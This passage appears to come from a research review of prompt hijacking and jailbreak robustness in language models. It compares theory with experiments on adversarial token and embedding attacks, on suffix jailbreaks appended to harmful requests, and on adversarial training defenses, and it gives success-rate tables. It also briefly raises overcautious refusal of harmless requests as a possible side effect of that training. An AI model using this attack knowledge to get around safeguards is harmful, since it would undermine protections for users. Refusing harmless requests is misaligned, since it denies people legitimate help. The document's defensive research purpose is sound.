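Length had a less consistent effect than in the theory. Ten tokens of made-up words changed some answers. For GPT-5.4, the drop on the worst-affected questions kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, but for GPT-5.5 it leveled off after 100.

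Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, the drop on its worst-affected tenth shrank from 20 points to 6. A small amount of reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but more reasoning didn't always help further. The theory doesn't cover this effect, because its models answer in a single pass.

### What the small models leave out

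Several differences between the two settings affect hijacking, and they don't all make language models safer.

| Feature | Models in the theory | Language models | Likely effect on hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | Any numbers | Tokens from a finite vocabulary | An attacker needs to control more of the prompt |
| Inputs and labels | Separate | Each token can serve as both | Input-only and label-only attacks have no exact counterpart |
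| Attention | Raw scores in linear transformers | Softmax and normalization | One token has limited pull, but added text draws attention from the question |
| Knowledge before the prompt | None, or one average task | Many facts and tasks | The model has an answer to fall back on |
| Purpose of examples | To teach a new weight vector | Often to identify a familiar task | A true example with a different answer can help |
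| Training after pretraining | None, except adversarial fine-tuning | Instruction tuning and other stages | Mixed |
| Reasoning before the answer | None | Possible | Usually protective |

The effect of a finite vocabulary is the easiest to measure. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) compared two attackers on Pythia-70M, a small language model. One could replace tokens at the start of the prompt with other tokens. The other could freely change the numbers that represent a token inside the model, making it similar to the unlimited attacker of Anwar and colleagues.

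An attacker who controlled one token's 512 internal numbers could dictate about 24 output tokens exactly. An attacker limited to real tokens had to replace about 12 of them to dictate one output token, and about 33 to dictate four. At each of these thresholds, attacks succeeded half the time. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 gives the attacker fewer than 16 bits of choice, while setting 512 numbers of 16 bits each gives 8,192 bits.

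The one-example result for linear transformers has a counterpart in language models, but only for attackers who can set the model's internal numbers, which ordinary users can't do. Fort points out that some systems insert images or retrieved documents directly as such numbers, which could expose them to stronger attacks.

Larger models were no better protected against this attacker. In Pythia-1.4B, an attacker who controlled one token's internal numbers could dictate about 128 output tokens. The number of output tokens an attacker could dictate rose roughly in proportion to how many internal numbers each token has, which is usually higher in larger models. Anwar and colleagues likewise found that extra layers don't reliably stop an attacker who can choose any values.

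Normalization and softmax also limit the effect of a single token in large language models, as they do in the GPT-2-style regression models. But *The Intrusion Pathway* shows that irrelevant text can still draw attention away from the question, so an attacker who can add many ordinary tokens doesn't need an extreme one.

Pretraining also changes what an example does. The regression models have to learn each task from the prompt, but a language model has already learned what a capital city is. In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway*, placing "The capital of France is Paris" before the question about Germany raises the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8, even though the added sentence names a different city. The sentence apparently indicates what kind of answer to give, and the model supplies the fact from its pretraining.

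Regression models trained on few tasks also used the examples to recall a known task. In the ideal case, correctly labeled, noise-free examples don't mislead a model that does this. Language models don't follow that ideal exactly, as GPT-2's answer about Nadal shows. They can also learn new tasks from a prompt. *Better and Worse with Scale* cites earlier work showing that larger models are better at learning arbitrary pairings of inputs and labels from examples. This ability is useful, but it could also make larger models easier to mislead with false labels.

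Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, has mixed effects. In the Eiffel Tower example of Jiang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B partly accounted for the word "not". It gave the wrong answer only after they added another true sentence that mentioned Chicago twice more. LLaMA-2-7B, which is larger but not instruction-tuned, gave the wrong answer only after eight repeats of the original sentence.

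But Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that models became less stable after this kind of training. They put made-up words in front of questions from MMLU, an older version of the benchmark, and measured how far accuracy fell on the tenth of questions where each model was worst affected. The drop was 14 points for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 21 points for the finished version. For Gemma-4-12B, it grew from 25 to 41 points. Gemma's accuracy without added text also rose from 59% to 79%, so more of its answers could change from right to wrong. That can't explain much of the change in Qwen, whose accuracy rose by only about one point.

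### Adversarial training against longer attacks

Fu and colleagues tested their square-root prediction on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. Their attacks were jailbreaks that add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. They trained each model to refuse such requests, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Six training lengths and eight test lengths gave 48 combinations per model.

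The theory suggests that an attack's success should depend on √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the length of the attacker's suffix and M_train is the length of the suffixes used in training. When the training and test attacks used the same method, this ratio had a correlation above 0.7 with the success rate in all five models. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case.

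Results for four other suffix attacks were mixed. Some models showed a clear correlation, but Llama-3-8B showed no significant correlation for any of the four. Two of these attacks almost never succeeded after training, so there was little variation for the ratio to explain. Fu and colleagues suggest training on several kinds of attack for broader protection.

These correlations show that longer training suffixes help and longer attacks do more damage, but they are weak evidence for the square root. Over the 48 combinations, the predicted ratio correlates at 0.96 with the plain ratio M_test / M_train. If the success rate were proportional to 1/M_train and didn't depend on the attack's length, its correlation with the predicted ratio would still be 0.83.

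The existing data allow a sharper test. The predicted ratio is the same for a model trained with 5 tokens and attacked with 5, a model trained with 10 and attacked with 20, and a model trained with 20 and attacked with 80. If the predicted ratio matters, the three attack success rates should be about equal. If the plain ratio of attack tokens to training tokens matters, the last model should be the most vulnerable.

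Fu and colleagues also argue that their regression attack resembles a token attack. One can write a token as a very long vector of zeros, except for a 1 in that token's position. Replacing one token with another then moves the vector by √2, or about 1.4 times its length. Their theory allows a comparable distance, of the same order as the length of an ordinary input.

The comparison is weaker in three other respects. The regression attacker can move an input to any point within an allowed distance, while someone writing a prompt can only choose from a finite set of tokens. The regression attacker also changes inputs without changing their labels, but each token in a language model is both an input and the correct prediction for the position before it, so changing one changes both. Finally, the regression attacker tries to cause the largest possible error, while a jailbreak aims for a particular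 kind of answer.

The defense probably works differently in language models too. The linear transformer becomes robust mostly by using its context less, but a language model that ignored its prompt couldn't answer anything. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained their models to answer ordinary requests normally. The trained models lost some usefulness but still wrote answers about as good as those of Davinci003, an older reference model. They seem to have learned to refuse harmful requests despite the suffix while still answering ordinary ones. A single linear layer can't learn to respond this selectively.

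Training with suffixes also reduced the success of two attacks that don't use them. Training with 20-token suffixes cut one attack's success from 76% to zero on Vicuna-7B and from 89% to zero on Qwen2.5-7B. The other's success fell from 84% to roughly 50% on Vicuna and from 71% to roughly 20% on Qwen, and longer training suffixes brought no consistent further gain. The theory covers only suffixes and doesn't explain either result.

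### Training on altered embeddings

Fu and Wang tested continuous adversarial training on six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, against six jailbreak attacks. They tested it with and without their proposed penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values.

In the table below, attack success is averaged over the six attacks. Usefulness is the share of comparisons in which a language model judge preferred the trained model's answer to Davinci003's.

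| Model | Attack success: original | After training | With the penalty | Usefulness: original | After training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 8% | 11% | 77% | 37% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 5% | 6% | 91% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 12% | 6% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 2% | 3% | 86% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 13% | 9% | 91% | 77% | 74% |
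| Gemma-2B | 22% | 6% | 6% | 64% | 42% | 40% |

Training on altered embeddings protected against attacks made of real words, as the theory predicts. It also made every model less useful, Mistral-7B most severely, with most of its usefulness lost. The models could have become less useful because they used the context less, as the linear model does, or for another reason, such as refusing harmless requests. Testing the trained models on harmless questions whose answers appear only in the prompt could distinguish these explanations. A model that had learned to use its context less would answer more of them incorrectly, while an overcautious one would refuse more often.

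The evidence for the penalty is weaker, because it made none of the six models both more robust and more useful. Vicuna and Mistral became more useful but slightly easier to attack, while Llama-2 and Qwen became harder to attack but slightly less useful. Gemma got slightly worse on both measures, and Llama-3.1 became slightly easier to attack and much less useful.

Besides the penalty, the two versions differed in the weight given to the adversarial part of the training, which Fu and Wang set to 0.5 in the standard version and 0.1 in their own. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral became more useful and less robust. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models, neither usefulness nor attack success changed in a consistent direction. They suggest that the optimizer rescales the training signal, which cancels much of the difference.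 Training with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty would show whether the penalty has any effect of its own.
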